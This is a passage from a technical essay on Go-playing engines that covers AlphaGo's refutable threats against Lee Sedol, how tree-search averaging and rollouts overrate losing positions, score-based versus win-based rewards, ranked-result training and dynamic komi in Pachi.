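A different attack found by Tseng and colleagues complicates this, because KataGo loses by giving something away. The attacker arranges the stones so that KataGo lets it capture two stones for no good reason and then needs to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and the attacker uses the delay to revive a dead group.

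This attacker won 91% of its games against a December 2023 network that used 512 simulations a move, but it did worse against deeper searches. Giving up the two stones would not have helped KataGo even without the rule. A few extra points elsewhere would not have made up for the revived group, but KataGo would have avoided the loss by keeping the two stones.

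## Desperate moves when behind

The best-known desperate moves by a Go engine come from the fourth game of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, on 13 March 2016. AlphaGo had won the first three games and was ahead in this one when Lee made a surprising move in the center. Nine moves later, AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning fell sharply, and it began making threats that Lee refuted easily.

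### Game 4

Lee played White. He took territory along the edges, let AlphaGo build influence at the top and in the center, and invaded that area from move 40. This plan staked the game on one big fight, which suits a player who expects to lose a long series of small exchanges, because a wider spread of results helps whoever is behind. By move 76, commentators had begun to think his position was lost.

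Move 78 was a white stone at L11, wedged between two black ones. Gu Li, a 9-dan professional, called it a "divine move". AlphaGo replied at K10, which commentators considered a mistake, according to Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*. In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a thread on Life in 19x19, Solomon argued that replying at L10 would have left Lee worse off. It was a hard move to find, and An Younggil, a professional who analyzed the game, said he had not seen it while watching.

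AlphaGo's estimate did not reflect the mistake at first. WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes Hassabis's tweet that the value network's output "was around 70% at move 79 and then dived on move 87".

Another member of the forum thread recalled an interview in which Hassabis put AlphaGo's probability for the wedge at less than 1 in 10,000, which was presumably the policy prior. AlphaGo keeps part of its search tree from one move to the next, but with such a low prior it would have had very little earlier analysis of the wedge to build on. Someone else in the thread linked a chart showing that AlphaGo spent its usual minute or so on move 79 but longer on move 87.

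At move 87 AlphaGo played Q9, and Lee answered at Q8. At move 161 it played A12, and Lee answered at A11. Kierulf, in *Wishful Thinking*, lists both AlphaGo moves among the threats that "just don't work". David Ormerod, who covered the match for the website Go Game Guru, described AlphaGo's moves from 87 to 101 as typical mistakes of programs that use Monte Carlo search.

AlphaGo had probably not yet lost the game at move 87. In Go Game Guru's analysis, Lee took the lead by move 92, and An identified AlphaGo's move 105 as the move that finally lost the game. If that is right, the bad threats turned a difficult game into a lost one. AlphaGo played well again between moves 131 and 141 but could not catch up, and resigned after move 180. Its published rule was to resign when its chance of winning fell below 10%, though press reports during the match gave the threshold as 20%.

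### How averaging can favor a refutable threat

Kierulf blames the search. AlphaGo was strong enough to find the correct answer to its own threat, but its search also tried replies in which the opponent played elsewhere. In those lines, AlphaGo carried out the threat and reached an excellent position, which raised the threat's average result.

Suppose an engine is behind and has two possible moves. A quiet move gives it a 20% chance of winning, whatever the opponent replies. A threat gives it a 90% chance if the opponent ignores the threat but only 17% if the opponent answers, because the exchange strengthens the opponent's stones. Minimax assumes the best reply, so it values the threat at 17% and chooses the quiet move. But if the opponent ignores the threat in 7 of every 100 simulations, the threat's average is 0.07 × 90% + 0.93 × 17%, or about 22%, and it looks better than the quiet move.

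The share of simulations that ignore the threat depends on the length of the search. Suppose that the opponent's policy prior is 0.7 for answering and 0.3 for one natural-looking move elsewhere, and that the exploration constant c is 5, as in AlphaGo. The selection formula then gives approximately these results:

| Simulations of the threat | Simulations that ignore it | Average winrate |
|---|---|---|
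| 100 | 7 | 22.1% |
| 400 | 17 | 20.1% |
| 1,600 | 38 | 18.7% |
| 10,000 | 99 | 17.7% |
| 100,000 | 321 | 17.2% |

The number of times the search tries the bad reply grows only with the square root of the total number of simulations, so running four times as many simulations roughly halves the bad reply's share of them. In this example, the threat loses its apparent advantage after about 450 simulations.

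In a long search, the gap between the average and the minimax value is approximately

c · P / (2 · √N)

where P is the prior of ignoring the threat and N is the number of simulations of the threat. The size of the prize drops out. If an ignored threat would win more, the opponent's side of the search abandons the bad reply sooner, and the two effects cancel.

A threat therefore looks better than a quiet move only if it lowers the winrate by less than this gap. If the exchange lowered the winrate by 0.2 percentage points instead of 3, the threat would keep its apparent advantage for about 140,000 simulations. Bad moves often lower the winrate this little when an engine is far behind, because the winrate curve is nearly flat there.

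Kierulf proposes using minimax for such moves, because whether the opponent answers a threat is a yes-or-no decision, not a statistical unknown. But minimax passes the evaluation's largest errors up the tree, which is why Silver and colleagues preferred averaging. Kierulf also mentions adjusting komi inside the search, as his program SmartGo does, but he doubts it would suit AlphaGo's value network.

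Rollouts are another reason a losing engine overestimates its chances, and a longer search may not correct the error. Their moves are often so bad that a group any competent player would save can die. Rollouts made up half of AlphaGo's evaluation.

Huang and Müller's *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go* tested ten leading programs from 2012 and 2013 on 15 positions on a 9 × 9 board. In each position, Black was to move but the game was lost, because White had two groups that were safe with reasonable play. If a program judges each group correctly in 60% of its rollouts, both survive in only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of them, and Black appears to be winning.

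The correct estimate of Black's chances was 0, but most programs gave between 30% and 50%. Fuego, an open-source program, rated every position above 30%, even with 128,000 rollouts. Zen did by far the best, and its programmers had described its rollouts as slow but very well informed. In an actual game against a professional in 2010, Fuego's estimate stayed close to 50% for thirty moves after the point where Huang and Müller thought the professional had already won.

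An engine with this kind of evaluation would keep attacking safe groups because those groups sometimes die in its rollouts. More simulations help only when the search tree grows deep enough to contain the defense. Otherwise, Huang and Müller write, the correct solution does not "trickle up" the tree until much too late.

### Testing the explanations against the moves

Averaging fits AlphaGo's choice of a forcing threat with an obvious answer, but it is harder to reconcile with such a long search. AlphaGo ran on more than a thousand processors and took extra time over move 87, so it would have passed 450 simulations almost at once. Averaging could therefore have produced the move only if AlphaGo evaluated the exchange as losing almost nothing.

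That is plausible, because such threats often give up something that is hard to evaluate. Go players use the Japanese word aji, "taste", for the possibilities that remain in stones that look dead or cut off. Kierulf says that the bad threats either lost points or reduced AlphaGo's future opportunities. If the evaluation missed the lost opportunities, the averaging would determine the choice of move.

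A value network that cannot rank lost positions could also cause desperate moves, but AlphaGo could probably still rank its moves. Morandin and colleagues' argument about winrates near 0 or 1 applies to the losing side too, since an engine has no reason to prefer a good move if every move leads to an estimate of almost 0. But AlphaGo did not resign for 93 moves after its estimate dropped sharply, so its search must still have given it at least a 10% chance. On the S-shaped curve used for SAI, the slope at 10% is more than a third of its maximum, which is steep enough for an engine to tell a point-losing move from a good one. AlphaGo's good tactics between moves 131 and 141 also suggest that it could still rank its moves.

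This argument is incomplete because the 10% is an average. Inaccurate rollouts and lines where the opponent ignores a threat could have kept it at that level even if the estimates after correct replies were all close to 0. In that case, the flat evaluation and the averaging would have acted together. Flatness alone explains the bad moves of an engine that plays on at 1%, but it does not explain well a collapse that began right after a 70% estimate.

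A third possible cause is limited search depth. Programmers have long known that a depth-limited search can hide a loss by delaying it. If a loss is ten moves away, the engine can insert a threat and its answer, which puts the loss twelve moves away, where the search may no longer see it. The loss then appears to be avoided, but the engine has only delayed it and damaged its position on the way.

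Limited search depth is the best explanation for the delay between moves 79 and 87. Ormerod suspected that the search had pruned away a line that mattered. That could mean one of Lee's later moves, such as the strong move 82, if it also had a very low prior. It cannot mean the wedge, which was already on the board by move 79. A member of the forum thread inferred from the late fall in the estimate that more time on move 79 would probably not have helped, because the refutation was too deep.

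The same explanation might cover the bad moves from 87 to 101, which jumped between the right side, the center, the top right and the bottom left. If AlphaGo was postponing bad news, its estimate should have risen slightly with each threat and fallen again after Lee's answer. Hassabis's figures stop at move 87, so they cannot confirm this. Move 161 is harder to explain this way because it came more than 70 moves after AlphaGo's estimate fell.

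The remaining explanation is that AlphaGo played the moves that would have worked best against itself. Its value network learned from games of self-play. If both sides overlooked deep refutations like Lee's in those games, the network would have learned to overrate such positions. This would explain the 70% estimate at move 79, but not the threats, because a copy of AlphaGo would have answered them as easily as Lee did. The replies in AlphaGo's search tree also came from a policy network that had learned from human games, not from self-play.

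### Was it a reasonable gamble?

One defense of AlphaGo is that its reward makes a heavy loss no worse than a narrow one, so a losing engine might as well invade everywhere. Mile Gu, a professor at Nanyang Technological University whom 9to5Google quoted after the game, gave a similar explanation. He wrote that when every reasonable move has a low winrate, AlphaGo turns to moves that turn the game around unless the opponent answers at exactly the right point.

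This is a good defense of an invasion that will probably fail, but not of a threat that destroys the engine's own later chances. Suppose a dead group would come back to life in 10% of games if the player left it alone, because the opponent may go wrong in the fighting around it. A direct threat to revive the group now works 1% of the time, and otherwise the opponent's answer kills it for good. The threat lowers the chance of reviving the group by nine percentage points, which is a loss even if the player doesn't care about the margin.

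AlphaGo similarly seems to have wasted its ko threats. A ko is a position in which the players could go on recapturing the same stone forever. The rules forbid an immediate recapture, so a player must first make a threat elsewhere that the opponent has to answer. Spare threats therefore help a player who needs a ko fight to catch up. Late moves such as 175, at P14, appear to have used up AlphaGo's supply. Wasting these threats could not have improved its chances against any opponent, including a copy of itself.

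Another example is move 101, when AlphaGo played T9, on the edge of the board. J10, close to the fighting in the center, might have made more sense as a gamble, and Lee played there three moves later.

Gu's phrase "the exact right point" could also describe either an answer that is hard to find or one that is obvious. A threat may have only one good answer among 200 legal moves, but almost every strong player will find it if it is obvious. In the numerical example above, the average depends on the prior of the wrong reply and the length of the search, so it measures how readily the search explores the wrong reply, which may have little to do with how likely Lee is to play it.

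### What strong players do instead

Strong players who are behind also need their opponents to make mistakes, but they usually try to make those mistakes likely. In game 3, Lee was losing when he started a complicated ko fight at move 131, and he resigned at move 176 after AlphaGo handled it correctly. In game 5 he tried another long shot at moves 167 and 169. DeepMind's commentary, *Game 5* (Fan, Gu and Zhou, 2016), describes Lee in the endgame as "exhausting every possible resource" while AlphaGo stayed slightly ahead. He played on to move 280, although AlphaGo's estimate of its own chances of winning had reached 92% at move 144.

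A player who is a little behind can also wait, playing solid moves, saving every ko threat, and leaving every weakness in the opponent's position unexploited until the opponent slips. Waiting does no harm if the opponent plays perfectly, since the game was lost anyway. An engine that uses up its threats immediately loses this option.

Lee was behind when he played move 78 and lost little by trying it. By most accounts it worked because AlphaGo answered badly. The move posed a harder problem than move 87 did, and even a professional watching the game missed the strongest reply. Solomon first wondered whether move 78, a wedge, was a bluff, but withdrew the suggestion because most players agreed that it was the best move available as well as the most complicated.

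To choose such moves on purpose, an engine would need to estimate how hard each reply is for its particular opponent to find. AlphaGo's policy prior is a crude estimate of this, since it predicts how often strong amateurs would play a move. But AlphaGo used it to decide where to search, and evaluated the resulting positions without considering how hard the replies were for the opponent to find.

Engines also make bad forcing moves when they are not behind. In game 5, AlphaGo made an exchange at moves 58 and 59 that killed one of its own groups. Fan and colleagues called the choice foolish from the standpoint of finding the best move, but they found that AlphaGo's winrate had barely changed and that it "was not confused the way it had been in game 4". Its estimated chance of winning rose from 56% at move 26 to above 70% by move 68. Redmond suspected that AlphaGo had missed a standard capturing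 sequence that human players learn to recognize. An engine can make this kind of misreading without being desperate, so the reward may not explain every strange move in game 4.

### Engines without rollouts

AlphaGo Zero and its successors evaluate positions with a neural network alone. This removes the inflated winning chances that badly played rollouts produce, because a network can learn from finished games that two safe groups will survive. The search tree still averages results, but the effect can be much weaker. With KataGo's exploration constant of 1.1 in place of AlphaGo's 5, only about 1 simulation in 100 would explore ignoring the threat in the earlier example, compared with 7, and the search would already prefer the quiet move.

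Very lost positions are still a problem. Suppose an engine has a 0.1% chance of winning and a useless threat lowers it by 0.01 percentage points. By the formula above, even with KataGo's constant, the engine would need almost 3 million simulations of the threat before the quiet move had the higher average. The error in the network's estimates is also likely to be larger than that 0.01-point difference. An engine that maximizes only its winrate is therefore still likely to play pointless threats when it is far behind, though probably fewer in positions like AlphaGo's at move 87.

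There is little direct evidence on this. Aja Huang said in June 2016 that DeepMind had patched the weakness from game 4. AI Sensei, which sells game analysis with KataGo, claims in its review *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) that KataGo "would remain calm" after move 78 and keep a comfortable lead. That claim concerns the mistake at move 79 and is not evidence of how KataGo would play when behind. KataGo also gives some weight to points, so its play in lost positions is not a clean test of an outcome-only reward.

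The ring attack on KataGo shows that an engine's estimated chance of winning can collapse late, like AlphaGo's in game 4 against Lee Sedol, even if the engine doesn't use rollouts. By the time the estimate drops, there may be no risky moves left to try.

Most published games by strong engines end in resignation, before the positions in which a pure winrate maximizer has least reason to prefer one move to another, so much of how engines play when far behind is never seen. Games at odds are an exception, because the engine starts them in a losing position. In a pairs game in May 2017, Gu Li and one copy of AlphaGo played against Lian Xiao and another copy. According to CWI's *AlphaGo*, a collection of the program's games, Gu's AlphaGo proposed resigning when their side was losing, and Gu refused. He agreed when it proposed resigning again some moves later.

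## Rewarding the margin itself, and what it costs in wins

The most obvious way to stop an engine from giving points away is to make the final margin its reward. It would then have a reason to keep every point when ahead and to lose by less when behind. Go programmers tried this long before AlphaGo, but by the end of 2007 the leading programs were counting wins instead.

### From averaging points to counting wins

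*Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Coulom, 2006) describes a version of Crazy Stone that played 9 × 9 Go and averaged the scores of its rollouts, so a simulated win by 30 points counted 60 times as much as a win by half a point. This version won 61% of its games against Indigo, another Monte Carlo program. Against GNU Go, a conventional open-source program, it won only 36%, even with 16 minutes per game.

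In a footnote to *Monte Carlo Strategies for Computer Go*, Chaslot, Saito and colleagues (2006) mention that some programmers averaged the final scores and others used the percentage of wins, and that many factors seemed to affect the choice. Their program, Mango, played better when it averaged scores. But they argued that a program that is ahead has little need to measure its lead, and suggested adjusting a target score in the search to make it play more safely.

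The French program MoGo valued each simulated game at 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, instead of using its score. In *Modifications of UCT and sequence-like simulations for Monte-Carlo Go*, Wang and Gelly say they did this because it was "much more robust". They published no match results for this change, although they did for others. For example, adding small patterns to make the random games more sensible raised MoGo's winrate against GNU Go from 41% to 80%.

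Before it used patterns, MoGo won 42% of its games against GNU Go with 20 seconds per move, while Crazy Stone won 36% with 16 minutes per game. These time limits are probably similar, since a 9 × 9 game is short. But the programs also used different search formulas and different computers, so the gap is weak evidence that counting wins works better.

Coulom also switched to choosing the move with the best winning rate, as he describes in his November 2007 slides, *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone*. One slide on the program's style is titled "Win by 0.5, Lose by a lot", and two others show speculative attacks. Go programmers therefore knew about both slack and desperate moves more than eight years before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol.

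Counting wins soon became standard. *Monte-Carlo tree search and rapid action value estimation in computer Go* (Gelly and Silver, 2011) counts each simulated game as 1 if Black wins and 0 if White wins. The idea may date back to 1993. According to *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go* (Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud, 2013), the first Monte Carlo Go program, Gobble, estimated winning probabilities that year, though other accounts describe it as averaging scores.

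Counting wins discards information, so it is not obvious why it should work better than averaging scores. Chaslot and colleagues note that the standard deviation of a simulated 9 × 9 score is usually below 40 points. Suppose it is 40, the scores follow a bell curve and the game is about even. An engine that averages scores then needs about 1,600 simulations to estimate the average with a standard error of one point. An engine that counts wins needs about 2,500 for the same precision, because one extra point raises the winrate by about one percentage point. Under these assumptions the score is the better measure, which may help to explain Mango's results.

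The noise in rollouts is not ideal, however, because safe groups sometimes die in them. Suppose a position is nearly settled, with a standard deviation of 10 points in the final score, but a safe group dies in 5% of simulations and changes the score by 60 points. These deaths move the average score by 3 points. They move the winrate by about 2.5 percentage points, because about half of those simulations would have had the same winner anyway. That is equivalent to a score error of only 0.6 points. Counting wins limits how much any one simulation can change the estimate.

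### A higher average and fewer wins

Better simulations would reduce these errors, but the average margin would still be the wrong target for an engine that has to win. Morandin and colleagues point out that, in that average, a small chance of a huge win can outweigh a large chance of winning by half a point.

Suppose one move wins by half a point for certain. Another wins by 60 points one time in four and otherwise loses by half a point. The second move's average margin is

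0.25 × 60 - 0.75 × 0.5 = 14.6 points

An engine that maximizes the average margin will choose the second move, which loses three games in four. It would choose this move even if the move won only one game in 60, because the average margin would still be slightly above half a point.

The example is extreme, but the same problem arises in ordinary close games, because an engine that counts only points has no reason to avoid risk when ahead.

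Tree search adds another difficulty, because a single point changes a game's value very little. On a 9 × 9 board, margins run from -81 to 81. Dividing them by 81 gives the scale from -1 to 1 that the search formula expects, so one point changes the value by about 0.012. When an engine counts only wins, the point that decides a finished game changes the game's value from -1 to 1, which is about 160 times as much.

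This makes it easier for averaging to hide a losing move. Suppose a threat gains 20 points if the opponent ignores it and, as in the earlier example, the opponent's policy prior is 0.7 for the correct answer and 0.3 for playing elsewhere. With KataGo's exploration constant and 400 simulations, about 22 simulations ignore the threat, and the average overrates it by 1.1 points. An engine that rewards points could therefore play the threat even if it loses the point that decides the game. For an engine that counts wins, the same threat would turn a certain win into a certain loss, and a few simulations with bad replies could not hide that.

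### An engine trained on points

These arguments do not show how much strength an engine would lose by learning to maximize points. Go programmers generally believed that this approach would not work, but Pasqualini and colleagues found no published evidence for this. To test the belief, they built Leela Zero Score, a version of Leela Zero that learned to predict the final margin on a 9 × 9 board.

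The engine's training target was the final score difference, divided by 81, instead of a win or loss, and its search compared expected scores instead of winrates. It never resigned, and it kept playing as long as it could still gain points. In each training cycle, it played 2,000 games against itself and then trained a new network on recent games. Although training rewarded points, the new network replaced the old one only if it won at least 55% of 400 games between them.

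The first network was very small, and the group enlarged it several times as progress slowed. They had decided in advance to stop after 40 cycles without a promotion, and they reached that point after 1.4 million self-play games. The last enlargement, at about 900,000 games, brought no important improvement.

The best network then played 15 games against Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and a co-author of the paper, and lost 14. It used 400 simulations per move in ten games and 20,000 in the other five, which included its only win. It was often clearly ahead, but in several balanced positions it attacked to increase its margin and lost the game instead.

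The objection to average margins predicts this behavior, but Leela Zero Score also had weaknesses that the objection doesn't explain. It seemed to avoid sacrificing a few stones for a better final result, and it failed to foresee its opponent's sacrifices. A good sacrifice gains points, so an engine that maximized points well would make it. Some of the losses must therefore have come from poor evaluation, not from the choice of target.

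For a more precise comparison, Pasqualini and colleagues played 14 of the score-trained networks against 32 SAI networks that maximized their winrate. They measured strength in Elo, where a player rated 400 points higher should win about ten games for every one lost. After the first 200,000 training games, Leela Zero Score stayed about 1,500 points behind SAI at the same stage of training. By the Elo formula, Leela Zero Score would win about one game in 5,600.

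That figure is an extrapolation and probably exaggerates the gap. The best score-trained network won 48% of its games against a SAI network rated about 3,000 and 15.5% against one rated about 3,500. A player rated 3,000 should win only about 5% of games against one rated 3,500, so the score-trained network's win rate fell more slowly than the rating formula predicts. Still, it lost most of its games against the 3,500-rated network, which was far weaker than the best version of SAI.

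The experiment supports the view that training directly on points makes an engine much weaker, but it was a single training run on a small board. The group based its training settings on Leela Zero and SAI, which learned from wins, and scaled the scores to avoid changing much of the search code. On that scale, the scores of close games differ very little, and different settings might have narrowed the gap in strength. A one-point change in the margin can reverse a win-or-loss target but barely changes a score target. This counts against an argument Pasqualini and colleagues mention, that training on scores is unstable because one point can change the winner. That one point is more likely to cause difficulty when the engine has to win a close game.

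### Mixing points and wins

If paying only for points costs too many wins, a natural compromise is to reward both. Shibahara and Kotani (2008), in *Combining Final Score with Winning Percentage by Sigmoid Function in Monte-Carlo Simulations*, proposed joining the two with a sigmoid, the S-shaped curve that SAI later used to model winrates. In its simplest form, this means giving a simulated game with margin m the value

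1 / (1 + exp(-k · m))

where k sets the steepness. If k is very large, the curve is almost a step from 0 to 1, and the engine in effect counts wins. If k is very small, the curve is almost a straight line over the possible margins, and the engine in effect averages points.

No value of k removes the conflict. The table compares the certain half-point win with the gamble from the earlier example, and shows how much the engine gains by turning a 10-point win into a 20-point win:

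| k | Certain half-point win | Gamble for 60 points | Gain from 10 to 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.00005 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.31 | almost 0 |

At k = 0.1, the extra ten points add noticeably to the engine's reward, but it takes the gamble. At k = 1, it refuses the gamble, but the extra points add almost nothing. The engine refuses only if k is above about 0.6, and the curve is then so steep that points beyond a lead of ten add little, so the engine would still play slack moves with a large lead.

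Another mixture keeps the reward for winning and adds γ per point of margin, so that the winner by m points receives 1 + γm and the loser receives the negative of that. With γ = 0.01, the engine will trade about one percentage point of winrate for two points of expected margin. KataGo adds a bounded function of the score to the reward for winning, which limits how much it can gain by pursuing a very large margin.

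### Ranking results instead of pricing them

Schmidt, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric*, tried to avoid having to decide how much a larger margin is worth relative to a win. Their version of AlphaZero needs only a ranking of the possible results, for example that a win by 10 is better than a win by 1, which is better than a loss. The reward for a game is the fraction of recent self-play games whose results were worse for the same side.

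Suppose the only possible results are these three, and consider 100 recent games early in training and 100 later, when the engine has learned to win by more:

| Result | Early games | Early reward | Later games | Later reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Win by 1 | 40 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Win by 10 | 10 | 0.90 | 40 | 0.60 |

A win by 1 is better than the 50 losses, so its reward is 0.50. Early on, a win by 10 is also better than the 40 narrow wins, so its reward is 0.90. Only the ranking of results matters, so the rewards would be the same if the larger win were by 100 points. Before the first game, all results have the same reward, so the engine starts with random play.

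The reward for each result changes during training, so the network cannot learn to predict it directly. Instead, it predicts the result, and the program converts that prediction into a reward using the latest ranking. In Schmidt and colleagues' test game, where faster wins rank higher, the network estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, and the number of moves left if the game ends in a win or in a loss.

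The method removes the need to choose by hand how much winning chance to trade for a larger margin, but its rewards still set that trade-off. In the early games of the example, a win by 10 is worth 1.8 times as much as a win by 1, so the engine would give up a certain win by 1 for any chance above 56% of winning by 10, even if it otherwise lost. Later, when large wins are common, it would need a chance above 83%. The risk it accepts therefore depends on how often its recent games ended in each result.

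The objection to average margins can also apply here if the ranking distinguishes between losses. Suppose half the games are losses and half-point results are rare. A half-point win and a half-point loss then rank close together and each earn a reward of about 0.5, while a 60-point win earns almost 1. The gamble that wins by 60 points one time in four and otherwise loses by half a point has an average reward of about 0.63, so the engine would choose it over a certain half-point win.

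Schmidt and colleagues offer a remedy, though they present it as a way to recognize that a win and a loss differ in kind. They treat each game as half of an imaginary two-game match in which the players swap sides. A player who wins both games earns a full point. If each player wins one, the player with the better result wins the match but earns only a fraction α of a point. This leaves a gap in value between the worst win and the best loss. With α = 0.5, the certain half-point win in the example is worth about 0.63 and the gamble only 0.50, so the engine takes the win. But someone has to choose α, and with a value above 0.75 the engine would take the gamble again.

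They tested the method on the opposition game, a simplified chess endgame. Each player has only a king and wins by reaching the far side of the board or capturing the other king. If neither player wins within a set number of moves, the game is a draw. A program can calculate perfect play on the 3 × 9 board they used, so they could compare each trained engine with a perfect opponent. After every 25 self-play games, the engine played an 18-game match in which faster wins and slower losses earned more credit.

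The engine rewarded only for the result had trouble reaching a perfect score. It sometimes delayed a won game until the time limit made it a draw, and it had to unlearn this. Even at the end of training, it did not defend lost positions as well as possible. An engine with a hand-tuned reward for speed learned perfect play quickly, but the researchers used that same reward to score the matches.

The engine with ranked results started more slowly because it first had to build up a record of games, but it then improved quickly without any such formula. A version with α = 0.5 learned faster at first but stalled for a while before improving further.

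In this game, slack moves made the engine miss wins, and ranking the results gave it a reason to avoid them. But the game is so small that an engine can learn to play it perfectly, and a perfect player can always choose the fastest win without risking a loss. The test therefore could not measure how many wins the engine would give up for a better-ranked result when it was unsure of the outcome, as a Go engine usually is. Schmidt and colleagues suggested trying the method on games with scores, such as Go, but did not do so.

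## Moving the winning threshold: dynamic komi and engines that know the win probability at every komi

Rewarding an engine for points makes it win fewer games. Dynamic komi keeps the reward for winning but changes what counts as a win inside the search. An engine with a 20-point lead can search as if its opponent had 20 extra points. A move that keeps the whole lead then wins about half of the simulated games, and a move that gives points away wins clearly fewer. The real komi still decides the game, so the opponent doesn't need to know about the change.

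The shift moves the engine off the flat end of its winrate curve, where giving away two points barely lowers its chance of winning. On the S-shaped curve from earlier, with b = 0.5, giving away two points after the shift lowers that chance by 23 percentage points, as it would in a level game.

An engine that is behind can do the reverse and give itself points until the position looks even. The most detailed early study of both cases is *MCTS with Information Sharing* (Baudiš, 2011), a master's thesis on the Go program Pachi. Baudiš wanted Pachi to wait for the opponent's mistakes when far behind in a handicap game, as strong humans do, instead of playing moves that are easy to refute.

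### Two ways to set the komi

Pachi evaluated positions with rollouts, which makes dynamic komi easy to add. The program only has to apply the changed komi to each rollout's final count before recording a win or a loss.

The simpler of Baudiš's two main algorithms depends only on the handicap and the move number:

extra komi = 7 · (handicap stones) · (1 - move / 200)

If Pachi takes Black with six handicap stones, it starts the game by adding 42 points to White's score, or 7 per stone. The adjustment falls to 21 points at move 100 and to zero at move 200. Baudiš estimates that a handicap stone is worth about 14 points, so the formula initially cancels only half of Black's advantage. Any value between 4 and 14 points per stone worked about equally well.

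The other algorithm adjusts the komi according to Pachi's own winrate. If the winrate at the current internal komi is above 0.50, Pachi makes the komi one point harder for itself. If it is below 0.45, Pachi makes it one point easier. This keeps the search working on a game that looks even or slightly unfavorable. Because the algorithm holds the winrate nearly constant, the winrate no longer indicates who is ahead, but the komi gives a rough estimate of the margin. Early estimates fluctuate too much for this method, so Pachi uses the handicap formula for the first 20 moves.

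Near the end of the game, a value-based komi can oscillate. Suppose Pachi has a settled lead of 5.5 points. With 5 points of extra komi it wins every simulation, so it raises the komi to 6. It then loses every simulation and lowers the komi back to 5, and the cycle repeats. Baudiš added a ratchet to stop this. When the winrate falls below 0.45 while Pachi is giving extra komi, it records that komi and never again gives as much.

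The ratchet does not apply when Pachi is behind. Baudiš preferred the oscillation in that case, so that the program would keep trying to even the game instead of settling for a loss. He capped the points it could grant itself at 30 and stopped granting any once the game was about 95% over, since otherwise it would not resign when it should.

Pachi also changes the komi several times while it searches for a single move. The averages in its tree therefore mix results from different thresholds. For example, a move may have earned half its wins at 5 points of extra komi and the rest at 8. Baudiš expected this mixing to do harm, but changing the komi during the search worked much better than changing it once per move. Baudiš (2011) conjectured from this that search trees tolerate changes to the evaluation partway through a search.

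### The programmers' doubts

Go players who did not write programs had suggested dynamic komi long before Baudiš tested it. According to Baudiš, most program authors were sceptical because it puts deliberate errors into the search tree, and nobody had a rigorous way to handle them. A few had tried it anyway. Many Faces of Go used a schedule much like his handicap formula, and Hiroshi Yamashita had independently built a version based on the average score into his program Aya.

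In the bell-curve model, extra komi can make an engine risk a won game, as the sceptics feared. Suppose a solid move gives the engine an expected margin of 20 points with a standard deviation of 4, so that it is practically certain to win. A more ambitious move has an expected margin of 22 points but a standard deviation of 20, and wins 86% of the time. With 20 points of extra komi, the solid move wins 50% of the simulated games and the ambitious move 54%, so the engine plays the ambitious move and accepts a 14% risk of losing the real game.

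When the engine is behind, dynamic komi causes the opposite error. Suppose the same numbers have their signs reversed and the engine grants itself 20 points. The solid move, which almost never wins the real game, now looks slightly better than a gamble that would win it 14% of the time, so the engine would play the solid move and lose by a smaller margin. On the computer-go mailing list, Stefan (2011) warned against this, saying that a program giving a handicap should probably not grant itself more komi as its winrate drops. In the same exchange, Don Dailey called the solution people usually propose "probably self-defeating".

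The model treats the margin as a fixed distribution and leaves out how the opponent's strength affects later moves. A weaker opponent loses points steadily over the whole game, so an engine that is behind can catch up with solid play and avoid gambles that would put it further behind if they failed. Whether the engine should play as if the game were level depends on how many more mistakes its opponent is likely to make.

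In another post, Stefan proposed a more cautious version that searches at the true komi first. If the best moves come out too close to tell apart, the engine searches again at a changed komi, considering only those moves. It repeats this with larger changes until one move stands out. In the example above, the first search would eliminate the ambitious move, because it wins 14 percentage points less often than the solid one. The extra searches take time, however, and the small losses in win probability that this method allows could add up over many moves.

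### What Pachi gained

Baudiš tested the value-based method in even games on a 19 × 19 board. Against a copy of Pachi without dynamic komi, it won 54.2% of games at 3.6 minutes per game, with a margin of error of 3.4 percentage points. It won 55.6% at 10 minutes, 59.4% at 20 and 58.3% at 30. Against GNU Go, Pachi won 29.0% of games with the method and 27.3% without dynamic komi. That difference is well within the margin of error, although Baudiš thought, based on many other tests, that the method gave a small real improvement.

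Testing a program against its own copy often exaggerates an improvement, since the change under test is the only difference between the players. The evidence from even games is therefore modest. A version that set the komi from the average score of the rollouts did worse than plain Pachi without dynamic komi, winning 46% of the games between them.

The gains were much larger in handicap games. When Pachi took Black with extra stones against GNU Go's strong setting, both the handicap formula and the value-based method clearly raised its winrate. When it played White and gave stones to GNU Go's weakest setting, only the value-based method helped. Baudiš does not explain the difference. One possible reason is that the formula gives White its bonus on a fixed schedule, even after White has caught up.

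Even with dynamic komi, Pachi did not match a conventional program here. GNU Go's weakest setting won more often than Pachi did when given the same handicaps against GNU Go's strongest setting. Baudiš cautions that GNU Go's win rate may be inflated because it was playing against itself.

### Why a network trained at one komi gets in the way

A rollout produces a final score, which the program can compare with any threshold. A value network such as AlphaGo's produces a single number, its estimate of the result at a komi of 7.5. If it gives a 99.99% winrate, the program can't calculate from that number what the winrate would be if it had 20 fewer points. An engine that averages rollouts with a value network, as AlphaGo did, could move the threshold only for the rollout half of its evaluation.

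This limitation also affected ordinary games, because many human tournaments and servers use a komi of 6.5. Most programmers ignored the one-point difference, which rarely matters. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (2017) found that Black won by exactly half a point in only 0.78% of the 6.5-komi games it examined. It did matter in March 2017, when DeepZenGo, a version of Zen with neural networks, lost to the professional Mi Yuting at the World Go Championship. One of its programmers then suggested having the rollouts count a komi of 5.5 while the network assumed 7.5, so that the average of the two would behave roughly like 6.5.

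The workaround doesn't extend to 20 points, and training a separate network for each komi would take a lot of computing time. Wu and colleagues took about three weeks to generate 30 million self-play games on four graphics cards, and about two more weeks to train each network.

### Forty-one winrates from one game

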